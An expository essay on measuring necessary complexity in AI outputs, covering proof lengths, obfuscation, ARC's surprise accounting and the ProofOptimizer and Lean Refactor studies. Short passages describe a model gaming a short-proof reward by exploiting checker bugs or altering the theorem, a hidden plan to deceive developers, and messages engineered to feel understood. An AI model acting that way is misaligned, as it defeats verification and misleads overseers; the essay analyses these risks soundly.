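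Zenil and colleagues used a different method to study sequences of behaviour in ants, fruit flies and rats. They ran a sample of about 2.8 trillion very small Turing machines, found the smallest one that printed a given sequence, and used its running time to estimate depth. This can detect patterns that compressors miss, but the machines print only short strings. The researchers cut longer strings into pieces and combine the results, which could easily miss a computation that links distant parts of a proof.

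### Finding, regenerating and checking

Even a perfect measure of depth would be a poor basis for a penalty, because depth is only the time it takes to regenerate an output from a near-shortest description. It doesn't measure how long it takes to find the output or to check it.

The prime factors of a large number show the difference. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover two random 1,000-bit primes from their product in a reasonable time, but anyone who receives the primes can check them with one multiplication. By themselves, the primes are shallow, because they are nearly random and the quickest way to print them is to copy them. Given the product, though, their shortest description is an instruction to factor it, which is very slow to carry out. Bennett would say that the primes are deep relative to the product.

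| Output | Time to find | Time to regenerate (depth) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors, given the product | Infeasible by known methods | Infeasible by known methods | One multiplication |
| Shortest proof, given the theorem | Often very long | Very long, unless a short program can find it quickly | Short: roughly in proportion to its length |
| Shortest program for a task | Very long | Short: copy it | Long: nobody can read it, and tests cover only some cases |
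| Endgame table | Months | Months | One pass through the table |
| Table of measured constants | Little computation, much measurement | Short: copy it | As long as repeating the measurements |

The shortest program for an output is itself shallow, even if finding it takes an enormous search or running it takes a long time. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out.

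A penalty on depth would barely reduce padding and would not rule out the unreadable program. It would most penalize the outputs that save the reader a long computation, such as the prime factors, the endgame table and the proof of a hard theorem, which are the outputs people most want from a strong model. When a question has only one correct answer, every correct output has the same depth, so the penalty can't lead the model to a better one. A large enough penalty can only make the model stop attempting the question, as an additive length penalty does on problems that need long solutions.

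Penalties on length and depth can also discourage a model from showing the working that lets a reader check its answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether either prime factor of a 2,000-bit number ends in 7. The answer "yes" is one bit of information and is shallow relative to the question, because a program can simply print it, but the reader cannot check it without factoring the number. Adding the two factors makes the output about 2,000 bits longer and much deeper, but lets the reader check it almost at once. Both penalties would favour the bare answer, which is worse for a reader who has no reason to trust the model.

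The factors would count as necessary if the definition of quality included ease of checking. An answer with the factors would then be better than a bare "yes", so a constrained penalty would keep them. This requires some measure of how long checking takes, which depends on who does it and what they already know.

It also requires the working to be short enough to use. Two prime factors fit on a page, but a forced win in chess has to include a response to every defence. If the defender has two reasonable replies at each of twenty moves, there are more than a million lines to examine. A program can check a full table of positions by comparing each position with those one move away. A player given the same table can look up any move but has no practical way to confirm that it wins.

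## Short in which language, and for which reader

The shortest program scored best of the four test outputs under Kolmogorov complexity, although nobody can read it. Code golf, in which programmers compete to perform a task in the fewest characters, produces small examples of the same problem. This Python program, written in that style, prints the primes below 100.

```
k=P=1
while k<99:
 if P%k:print(k)
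 P*=k*k;k+=1
```

A plain version tries every possible divisor.

```
for n in range(2, 100):
    has_divisor = False
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            has_divisor = True
    if not has_divisor:
        print(n)
```

The plain version is more than three times as long, but someone who knows a little Python and what a prime is can check it line by line. The short version relies on Wilson's theorem, which appears nowhere in the code. When the loop reaches k, P is the square of (k − 1)!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k − 1. By Wilson's theorem, if k is prime, (k − 1)! is one less than a multiple of k, so its square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by k. If k is composite, the remainder is 0.

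The short version also has almost no redundancy, which readers use to catch mistakes. If someone changes `k*k` to `k`, the program still runs and prints every prime, but it also prints 4, and nothing else in the code conflicts with the change. If someone changes `== 0` to `== 1` in the plain version, the condition no longer fits the name `has_divisor` on the next line, so a reader might notice.

### Smallest circuits as obfuscation

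Some programmers make code unreadable on purpose, for example to stop competitors from copying it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) print a Morse code translator that was a winning entry in an annual contest for obfuscated code, and remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". Their paper, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, proves that no general method can stop every program from revealing more than its input-output behaviour.

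They therefore propose a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which they define for circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. An obfuscator meets this goal if, for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Barak and colleagues observe that indistinguishability obfuscation is easy to achieve if computing time doesn't matter. Their method replaces each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Any two equivalent circuits of equal size then become the same circuit, so no test can distinguish the results. The argument works equally well with the first of the smallest equivalent circuits, so perfect minimisation is a form of obfuscation if we ignore computing time.

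This result is about how much the new circuit reveals of the old one, not how hard the new one is to read. Minimisation erases every choice that doesn't affect the function, such as dividing a calculation into meaningful stages. If one engineer designs a circuit clearly and another designs an equivalent one badly, minimisation turns both into the same circuit. A penalty that pushed outputs all the way to the minimum would likewise discard any structure the model had added to help the reader.

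The smallest circuit may still be easy to read. If a tangled circuit of a hundred gates only checks whether two inputs are both on, its smallest equivalent is a single AND gate, which makes that function obvious. Barak and colleagues prove that an *efficient* indistinguishability obfuscator would hide the differences between circuits about as well as any other obfuscator could. But their proof does not cover minimisation, because nobody has a fast general method for finding smallest circuits.

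### How lemmas and axioms shorten proofs

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can affect Kolmogorov complexity, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. Proof length has no similar limit, because a proof system without lemmas cannot add them, and its shortest proofs can be astronomically longer than those of a system that has them.

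In formal logic, the cut rule lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every theorem of first-order logic, which can generalise about objects but not about their properties, has a proof without cut. Pudlak (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* that removing cuts can make a proof vastly longer. No fixed number of repeated exponentials, such as the three in 2^(2^(2^n)), is enough to bound the new length in terms of the old length n.

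Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov both proved lower bounds of this kind. In *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979), Orevkov constructed a sequence of formulas whose proofs grow only linearly when they can use cut, the rule that allows lemmas. The sixth formula has a proof of at most 253 lines, but in resolution, which has no such rule, it needs at least 10^19200 clauses. One can read the formula as the claim that some number equals a tower of six 2s, given that every number has a successor and that 2^(y+1) = 2^y + 2^y. A proof with lemmas can establish general facts about exponentiation and reuse them, while a proof without lemmas has to do something much closer to counting.

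Lemmas shorten a proof partly because an argument doesn't have to be repeated. If each lemma in a chain of 30 uses the one before it twice, writing the proof out without lemmas would repeat the first lemma's argument more than 500 million times. Lemmas that begin "for every x" can shorten a proof far more, because each use can apply to a different and much larger x.

A lemma may also require a concept that the language cannot express. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) tests automated theorem provers on an example from the logician George Boolos. It uses a function f where f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2^y and f(3, y) is a tower of y 2s. The task is to show that f(5, 5) has a property d, given that 1 has it and that whenever a number has it, so does the next. The obvious proof counts up from 1, but f(5, 5) is larger than the number of atoms in the universe.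 Boolos showed that a first-order proof without cut needs at least roughly that many steps.

The short proof uses second-order logic, which can generalise about properties. A property is inductive if 1 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. The proof defines p(x, y) to mean that f(x, y) has every inductive property.

1. The property p(1, ·), which a number y has when p(1, y) holds, is inductive.
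2. If p(x, ·) is inductive, so is p(x + 1, ·).
3. Four applications of step 2 show that p(5, ·) is inductive, so p(5, 5) holds.
4. Hence f(5, 5) has every inductive property, and d is one of them.

The provers could not solve the problem or come up with the two definitions on their own. Once Benzmüller and colleagues supplied the definitions, several provers found the lemmas and the proof automatically. Combining the definitions into one made the search even faster, and one prover then needed only a few milliseconds. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), allowing cuts in first-order logic would not have helped, because the necessary lemma generalises about properties.

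Stronger axioms can also shorten proofs. Kurt Gödel found examples in 1936 similar to the sentence "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols" (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)). If Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, the sentence is true and has a proof there, but the proof has at least a googolplex symbols. A stronger system that proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence in a few pages.

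Pudlak gives a general theorem by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. Suppose no algorithm can decide what follows from a theory T together with the negation of a new axiom A. Then no computable function bounds how much adding A to T shortens proofs.

1. Suppose there were such a function. For any statement B, "A or B" follows immediately from A, so T with A proves it in little more space than it takes to write down.
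2. If T alone proves "A or B", the function would then give a limit on the length of T's shortest proof. One could check every proof up to that limit.
3. T proves "A or B" exactly when T together with "not A" proves B. The check would therefore decide what follows from T and "not A", which is impossible.

The theorem applies whenever someone adds an axiom that a theory containing basic arithmetic does not already prove. Even an extension that proves nothing new about the original subject can shorten proofs enormously. Gödel–Bernays set theory extends the usual set theory, ZF, with classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets. Both theories prove the same statements about sets. But for one sequence of such statements, Pudlak shows that the length of the shortest proofs grows no faster than about n² with classes, and at least as fast as a fixed power of an exponential tower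 of n 2s without them.

### Necessary for someone with which concepts?

C*(q) therefore depends on which concepts and axioms an output may take for granted, as well as on the measure of complexity and the standard of quality. Almost any advanced proof relies on many such concepts and axioms. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured about 460,000 entries in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. They assigned each entry a depth, the number of layers of earlier entries beneath it. At every depth up to about 300, the typical entry was between 50 and 120 tokens long. They then replaced each reference with what it stood for, down to the primitives. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. One seven-token entry expanded to 10^48 symbols, and the longest expansion reached about 10^104.

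These numbers come from expanding Mathlib's own definitions and proofs, so they don't show that every definition-free proof must be that long. Definitions also can't compress everything. In a simple model where the order of symbols matters, Aksenov and colleagues proved that a modest supply of definitions shortens the hardest strings by at most a constant factor. They argue that human mathematics is an unusually compressible part of formal mathematics. Compressibility may vary even within human mathematics, since *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that reusable lemmas are harder to obtain in analysis than in algebra.

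A length penalty can discourage a model from building up such a stock. Suppose proving a fact takes 100 tokens, stating it as a lemma takes 30 more, and each reference to the lemma takes 5. If the model uses the fact once, a lemma raises the total from 100 tokens to 135. If it uses the fact twice, the lemma lowers the total from 200 to 140. But if the second use comes in a later proof, a penalty that scores each proof separately doesn't count that saving against the lemma's added length, so it penalizes the useful lemma as if it were padding.

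AI-written libraries already keep much of their reasoning inside individual proofs, according to *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026), which compared four of them with Mathlib and two other human-written libraries. The average number of intermediate facts proved inside each proof ranged from 0.81 to 3.22 across the AI-written libraries, against 0.21 to 0.64 across the human-written ones. Between 14 and 37 per cent of declarations in the AI-written libraries were private, so no other file could use them, against 1 to 4 per cent in the human-written ones.

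A library's purpose may explain part of this. Mathlib's separate archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review, has 0.89 such facts per theorem, about as many as two of the AI-written libraries. But only 3.3 per cent of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in private declarations. Mathlib has also had more years of refactoring than the other six libraries. Asher and Pellegrino did not test whether any training reward caused the pattern.

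### Measuring length in the reader's own code

A measure can include the reader's knowledge by using a language model R as a stand-in for the reader. If P_R(y|x) is the probability that R gives to output y on task x, the reader-relative length of y is

C_R(y|x) = log₂ 1/P_R(y|x) = Σᵢ log₂ 1/P_R(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

This is the negative log probability of the output. A token takes more bits the less R expects it, as in prequential coding, from 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 to about 10 bits at 1/1,000.

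Such a measure could rank the two prime-printing programs correctly. Suppose the plain program has 60 tokens that average 1 bit each for R, while the short one has 30 tokens that average 4 bits. Their reader-relative lengths are 60 and 120 bits, so the penalty would favour the plain program even though it has more tokens.

The measure can also reward a good explanation. If R learns from what it has already read, a new definition takes many bits only when it first appears. A definition that takes 40 bits and shortens each of twenty later steps by 5 bits saves 60 bits overall, so the measure does not automatically rule out new concepts.

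Its main flaw is that it favours familiar statements over true or new ones. Suppose most readers expect a certain false step. R might give that step a probability of 1/2 and the correct one 1/1,000, so the correct step takes about 9 bits more to encode. A proof kernel would reject the false step, but most outputs have no such check.

Even among correct proofs, the penalty can be higher for a short, original argument than for a long, routine one. A familiar method that takes 1,000 tokens at 0.2 bits each totals 200 bits. An original argument of 40 tokens at 6 bits each totals 240, so the penalty would favour a proof 25 times as long. For the same reason, predictable padding adds almost nothing to the penalty. The table of constants adds a lot because nobody can predict the values, although it is easy to read.

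If R was trained on other models' proofs, it may perfectly predict their private notation even though no person can follow it. A low score would then show only that another model can predict the output. We can tell whether R's predictions are a fair substitute for human understanding only by comparing them with results from human readers.

### Why "reasonably (not maximally)" short

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher, included a more cautious idea in a work of fiction that lists principles for building a deliberately limited AI. Under the principle of "conceptual legibility", the system's solutions should ideally have "reasonably (not maximally) short descriptions" in its operators' concepts. The principle also covers intermediate steps, so that operators can inspect and understand the system's reasoning.

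Other principles on the list explain why one should stop short of the maximum. Yudkowsky argues that searching hard for the best solution by one standard tends to push other qualities to extremes too, so a limited system should accept an adequate solution. Similarly, he argues that the system should choose an unsurprising solution but not the least surprising one, because an unusual task may need a slightly unusual solution. The two prime-printing programs show the danger of minimising characters, and the original argument that scored worse than a long, routine one shows the danger of minimising surprise.

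One could turn this principle into a penalty by setting a budget of B bits and penalising only the excess, max(0, C_R(y|x) − B). Once an output is within the budget, making it more cryptic or more conventional doesn't reduce the penalty further. But someone has to choose B for each task. If B is below the necessary complexity for that reader, the penalty pushes the model to sacrifice quality, and if B is much too high, it doesn't penalise padding.

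The operators' present concepts may also be inadequate. In Boolos's example, a reader without the concept of an inductive property would need a proof with more symbols than there are atoms in the universe, but defining that concept makes a short proof possible. Operators willing to learn new concepts can therefore ask for much shorter descriptions. Yudkowsky warns that a system could instead send people a message designed to make them feel they understand a plan that remains inscrutable. A reward based on whether readers say they understand could encourage such messages.

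### Pricing an explanation

Another approach is to measure the complexity of an explanation of the output, and not of the output itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed a way to do this in 2024. The centre, known as ARC, is a nonprofit that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks mathematically. Its formula is

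total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts, in bits, how many things the explanation has to assume or point out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation. ARC compares the first term to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of the bound it proves.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs and fifteen AND or OR gates, some with a NOT on their inputs. The top and bottom halves each contain seven gates and use the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible input combinations.

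| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 256 log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND matches an OR in the other half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so stating that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit and removes almost 150 bits of surprise.

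The next explanation is that the NOT gates in the two halves always differ in the first layer and always match in later ones. Recording this pattern for 15 pairs of gate inputs takes 15 bits. If the AND and OR gates are random, the pattern gives the two inputs to the final gate a correlation of −0.125, which raises the chance that the final gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

The last explanation adds that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is then the negation of the top half. "Something or its negation" is always true, so no surprise remains.

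The third explanation takes 15 more bits than the second and saves only about 15.08, so it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Yet it provides most of what the complete explanation needs. Someone who rejected every observation that didn't clearly lower the total might have stopped at 107.25 bits.

ARC also has good reason to think that 23 bits is close to the minimum. The top half of the example was chosen at random, and the bottom half is its negation, joined to it with an OR, so any further structure would be accidental. More generally, if the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that produced a behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A failed search for a shorter version cannot provide this evidence about necessary complexity, but obtaining it requires knowing how the object was made.

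An output can have a low total and still be complex. All fifteen gates are gratuitous, because a circuit that always outputs TRUE does the same job. Minimisation would find that circuit, but would discard the structure that explains why the original works. Surprise accounting scores an explanation of the original, redundant gates included. As a penalty, it would favour outputs that can be explained briefly, even if they were much longer than necessary.

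The Alignment Research Center also allows for cases where no short explanation exists. If a network has memorised facts, the center would accept a lookup table as the explanation unless another explanation has lower total surprise. A table of patternless constants would therefore count as its own explanation.

### The choice of reference class, and ARC's position in 2026

The figure of 1 bit for the final OR gate assumes that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If it could equally have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs, specifying OR would take 4 bits. Identifying which of the fifteen gates it is would take about 4 more. The assumed distribution of circuits is called the reference class. When a commenter on the 2024 post raised this objection, ARC agreed that its choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary. It said it wanted to allow explanations to use several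 reference classes, including subjective ones that correspond to no exact probability distribution. It also acknowledged that the arbitrariness was an unresolved obstacle to making the method precise.

Another commenter asked how the method could apply to an unconfirmed claim, such as that a model never does something harmful. ARC suggested starting with what sampling can establish and looking for the best explanation of that. For example, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best explanation of why the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99 per cent of inputs, and it shows that the circuit outputs TRUE on all of them.

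By 2026, ARC had made more progress on estimating what networks do than on describing their structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of neural network with random weights. The method uses the weights instead of running the network on sample inputs, and it needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. An estimator for trained networks also has to take into account the structure that training adds.

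*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher's own view of that problem. The current best guess is to describe structure using forms of compression inspired by Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. For AlphaZero, this might mean a series of programs that generate the network, from a very short, slow one to longer, faster ones. The researcher calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

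Obfuscation also gives ARC a reason to study how a network develops during training. Most cryptographers believe that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. If a network's weights were obfuscated in that way, no efficient analysis of the finished network could recover more of the original algorithm than its input-output behaviour. ARC therefore hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

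*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also raises the difficulty of deciding what an explanation should cover. A model's hidden plan to deceive its developers may have no effect on its training performance, so an explanation that accounts only for performance could leave it out, but one that covers every irrelevant detail would be far too large. In a 2026 comment on that post, someone who had returned to ARC said the organisation now had much clearer answers to most of its questions.

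ARC's returning executive director describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. He considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within six to twelve months.

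## Shortening machine-written proofs

Penalising length requires a way to check that the shorter output is still good enough, and Lean's kernel provides one for formal proofs. Two valid Lean proofs of the same statement are equally good by that standard, so if complexity is measured by length, the longer proof's extra complexity is gratuitous.

The kernel itself can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding flaws in proof checkers. A reward for short proofs would give a model an incentive to exploit such bugs, because a bug that lets someone prove a contradiction allows a very short bogus proof of anything. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. In response to the bugs, he wrote a formally verified checker, which was one of the six kernels that accepted the compact Riemann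 proof. A shortener could also cheat by altering the theorem, so careful experiments compare the theorem's statement before and after shortening.

Seed-Prover, a ByteDance model, proved problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in 4,357 lines of Lean, with 16 times as many characters as the informal version. Some of the difference comes from Lean, which requires steps that a human reader would fill in. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the rest to training that rewards only correctness, and they trained a model to remove the excess length.

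### Training a model to shorten proofs

Gu and colleagues define the task as finding the least complex proof of a given statement, which is C*(q) with validity as the quality standard. They measure complexity in tokens, but their count ignores comments and line breaks, and a long name counts the same as a short one. A model therefore has no reason to strip comments or rename everything to a single letter, as it would in code golf.

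They had no large collection of long proofs paired with short ones, so they made their own training material.

1. A model turned written solutions into sketches of a few main steps, usually two to ten, with the details left blank.
2. The researchers made each blank step into a separate theorem, which gave them 518,000.
3. They threw out the theorems that Lean's automatic tools could prove immediately, leaving 307,000.
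4. Goedel-Prover-V2, an existing theorem-proving model, proved 145,000 of these, and those proofs became the ones to shorten.

The shortener, a model with 7 billion parameters, then learned from its own successes through expert iteration. In each round it wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The researchers trained it on the shortest valid version if that was at least 20 per cent shorter than the original. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

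They also trained a second version with reinforcement learning. For an original proof x and a rewrite y, with lengths |x| and |y|, the reward was

R(x, y) = (|x| − |y|) / |x|

if y was valid and no longer than x, and zero otherwise. Cutting a 100-token proof to 60 tokens earns 0.4. Brevity cannot make up for a wrong proof, as it can under an additive penalty, and nobody has to choose a price per token that suits both easy and hard theorems. A failed rewrite earns the same as no change, so the model can attempt drastic cuts without risk.

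The researchers tested both versions on Goedel-Prover's proofs of 194 problems from miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and 75 from PutnamBench, which takes its problems from an undergraduate competition. A linter, a simple program that deletes steps with no effect, first removed the most obvious padding. The table gives the average percentage by which each model shortened what was left.

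| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 24.3 | 57.2 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| Expert iteration | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning trained the model harder on length than expert iteration did, and it produced shorter proofs in a single attempt. But it also made the attempts more alike, so its best proof from 32 attempts was longer than expert iteration's.

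### How far the proofs shrank

Proofs shrank the most when the shortening was repeated. In each round, the expert-iteration model wrote 64 versions of a proof, Lean checked which were valid, and the shortest valid version became the starting point for the next round. These are the average lengths in tokens.

| Proofs | Original | After linter | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
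| miniF2F | 334 | 302 | 144 | 106 | 104 | 75 |
| PutnamBench | 1,468 | 1,359 | 1,123 | 975 | 969 | 811 |

Proofs shrank by an average of 87.9 per cent on miniF2F and 57.2 per cent on PutnamBench. Average proof length fell by less, 78 and 45 per cent respectively, because short proofs shrank by a larger proportion than long ones.

By round 6, the proofs had almost stopped getting shorter. Gu and colleagues then raised the number of attempts from 64 to 1,024 and made the model's choices more random. Two more rounds removed over a quarter of the remaining length on miniF2F and about a sixth on PutnamBench. Someone who stopped at round 6 might have concluded that the remaining length was necessary, when the search was just too limited to shorten the proofs further.

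The smaller gains on long proofs are probably also due more to the shortener's limits than to the proofs themselves. A long proof has more to cut but also more places where a cut can break it. About 63 per cent of the model's attempts on miniF2F were valid, but only 27 per cent on PutnamBench. Using Goedel-Prover to repair the failures from Lean's error messages hardly helped. Most of the repaired PutnamBench proofs were longer than the originals, and fewer than 2 per cent were shorter than the best version already found.

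The later *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) shortened the same PutnamBench proofs by an average of 70.4 per cent, compared with ProofOptimizer's 57.2. It used a general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, without further training, but gave it a searchable bank of 9,237 rewriting strategies and had it plan its changes before making them. Without the bank and the planning, the same model cut only 37 per cent, so better guidance nearly doubled the apparent share of gratuitous length. Each figure gives only an upper bound on the necessary length, which a better shortener could lower again.

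Gu and colleagues also tried their method on Seed-Prover's four published olympiad proofs, using about 3,000 hours of GPU time on each.

| Problem | Original tokens | Shortened tokens | Reduction | Speed-up in checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 44% | 1.02× |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 52% | 1.02× |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50% | 1.25× |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 54% | 1.81× |

If characters fell in proportion to tokens, the shortened proof of problem 1 is still about nine times as long as the informal one. But the whole proof was too long for the model to handle at once, so the researchers shortened each of its 80 lemmas and theorems separately and kept all their statements. This meant the method could not find a shorter proof that used different lemmas, however much computing time they spent. The Riemann proof was hard to shorten by deletion but shrank two-hundredfold when Sernau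 and his colleagues rewrote it, which suggests that this limitation could be serious.

### What a shortened proof looks like

One miniF2F problem asks for a proof that abc = −56, given that 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19. Goedel-Prover's proof is 214 tokens long and follows the usual school method.

1. Subtract the first equation from the second to get b = a + 6.
2. Subtract the first equation from the third to get c = a + 11.
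3. Substitute both into the first equation to get a = −4.
4. Work out that b = 2 and c = 7.
5. Multiply the three numbers to get −56.

The Lean version is clumsy in places. For example, the proof that b = 2 reads

```
have h₆ : b = 2 := by
  rw [h₃]
  rw [h₅]
  <;> norm_num
```

where h₃ and h₅ are the results of steps 1 and 3. ProofOptimizer reduced the whole proof to 11 tokens.

```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
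subst_vars
nlinarith
```

Here `linarith` is an automatic procedure for linear equations and inequalities, `subst_vars` substitutes the known value of a, and `nlinarith` extends `linarith` to products. The kernel accepts both proofs, so 203 of the 214 tokens were gratuitous under this measure. But the short proof omits the values of b and c and doesn't show where a = −4 comes from. A student learning the method would lose nearly everything useful, though someone who already knows it would be glad to skip the algebra.

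Other cuts do help a reader. For an inequality about the sides of a triangle, Goedel-Prover gave `nlinarith` a list of 18 facts to combine. ProofOptimizer kept six of them, and Lean checked the result in 1.2 seconds instead of 5.6. A reader can see from the shorter list which facts are enough. Deleting the unused lemmas from the padded proof among the four test outputs would help in a similar way.

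A token count does not distinguish between these two kinds of cut, because a call to a powerful automatic procedure counts as one token however much reasoning it replaces. Gu and colleagues found that many miniF2F proofs could shrink to a single step, usually such a call.

### Short proofs that take longer to check

Replacing written reasoning with automation can also leave more work for the computer, and some of the shortened proofs became far slower to check. Most became faster, however. Checking sped up by more than 10 per cent for 50 of the 75 proofs on PutnamBench and 114 of the 194 on miniF2F.

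In one such case, the task is to prove that two positive whole numbers m and n add up to at least 72 if their greatest common divisor is 8 and their least common multiple is 112. If the sum were smaller, both numbers would be at most 71. The original proof applies a quick arithmetic procedure to each of the 71 possible values of m, which eliminates 69 of them, and then checks every n for the other two. ProofOptimizer deleted the quick procedure, since the proof is valid without it, and left Lean to search through all the pairs. Checking time rose from 4.9 to 74.6 seconds.

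The deleted step was gratuitous if the proof only has to be valid, but necessary if it also has to be fast. Gu and colleagues got rid of such slowdowns on miniF2F by minimising heartbeats, Lean's count of computing work, instead of tokens. The resulting proofs were somewhat longer, averaging 96 tokens instead of 75.

Lu and colleagues found the same conflict. When their system aimed only for short proofs on miniF2F, checking time doubled on average, with each proof's percentage change weighted equally. A few proofs that became very slow caused this increase, and total checking time still fell. When the system preferred strategies known to save time, the average proof checked 30 per cent faster. Shortening also affected whether proofs kept working in later releases of Lean's library. On miniF2F, 166 of the 194 shortened proofs still worked in the newest version tested, compared with 140 of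 the originals, but on PutnamBench the originals were more likely to keep working.

A contest at a 2026 NeurIPS workshop included this trade-off in its score, which was the average of three percentages: the reduction in length, the reduction in heartbeats, and the share of required Lean versions that accepted the proof. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the winner among systems built on open models, which averaged 82.18 on 60 problems. Since every proof passed on all the required versions, the reductions in length and heartbeats must have averaged about 73 per cent.

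After the system had searched for almost 48 hours on four GPUs, a fixed routine of simple edits, such as deleting unused facts, improved 28 of the 60 proofs a little further. So the search had left small removable pieces in nearly half the proofs. The score had no term for readability and did not count comments, so adding or removing them did not change it.

### Evidence about readers

Gu and colleagues hope that shorter proofs will be easier for people to understand, but they did not test this on readers. Their closest evidence comes from training two copies of a model, one on Goedel-Prover's proofs and the other on shortened proofs of the same theorems. The shortened proofs averaged 85 tokens instead of 147, and the copy trained on them did about 2 per cent better on miniF2F. The removed material was therefore not much help to that model, though the gain is small and a person might have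 missed the deleted steps more.

Lu and colleagues found that the shortened proofs relied on fewer other results in 42 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. They take this as a sign of real logical simplification and better readability. Counting dependencies guards against a model that shortens proofs by citing obscure library theorems. However, the 11-token algebra proof would pass this test, because it cites no theorems and relies on automatic procedures instead.

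Their results on human-written proofs suggest some caution about treating everything removable as waste. Their system shortened proofs from four research-level projects by an average of 20 to 34 per cent, depending on the project. Machine-written competition proofs shrank by 70 to 88 per cent, which fits the view that models pad more than people do. But the comparison is loose, because the research proofs depend on many other results and are harder to rewrite. The project cut most, by 34 per cent, was a Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, and someone writing a textbook companion has good reason to include steps that Lean could do without.

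A direct test would be to plant an error in the long and short versions of a proof, give each version to different readers, and see who finds it. One could also record what the readers say aloud as they work, as Letovsky did with programmers. This could show whether the 203 tokens removed from the algebra proof were padding or explanation for those readers.

### Reading the large AI proofs of 2026

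The original Riemann proof is a poor guide to how verbose models are by default, because its length was partly a joke. Landymore reports that Alpöge first explained the lack of a paper by saying it would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he had inflated the figure for fun. He had decided he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he "went off the Lean to lengthmaxx". The real length was about 60,000 pages.

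Sernau's rewriting made the proof easier to work with. According to Jay, only one of the original's about 175,000 files contained comments, and compiling them took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. The new version compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, and its readable edition includes extensive documentation and a guide to the code.

Jay estimated that the 76,000 lines of the compact edition correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but he used the joke figure for the original. Using the real figure gives about 310 pages. That is probably too low, since it assumes that a line of the compact edition contains no more mathematics than a line of the original. Rubinstein's guide is already 265 pages long and leaves much unproved.

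A shorter text also does not reduce what a reader must already know. In reactions that Torres collected, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years. Tao placed the original at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

Dehaye found that even the condensed version relies at one point on a positive number whose value it never works out. Lean accepts the argument, so the theorem evidently does not need the value, and calculating it would count as gratuitous. Dehaye, who wants to understand the structure behind the proof, considers the missing value a gap. He also proposed a known result from combinatorics, the Giambelli identity, as a first step towards a better proof, but by itself it does not shorten the current one.

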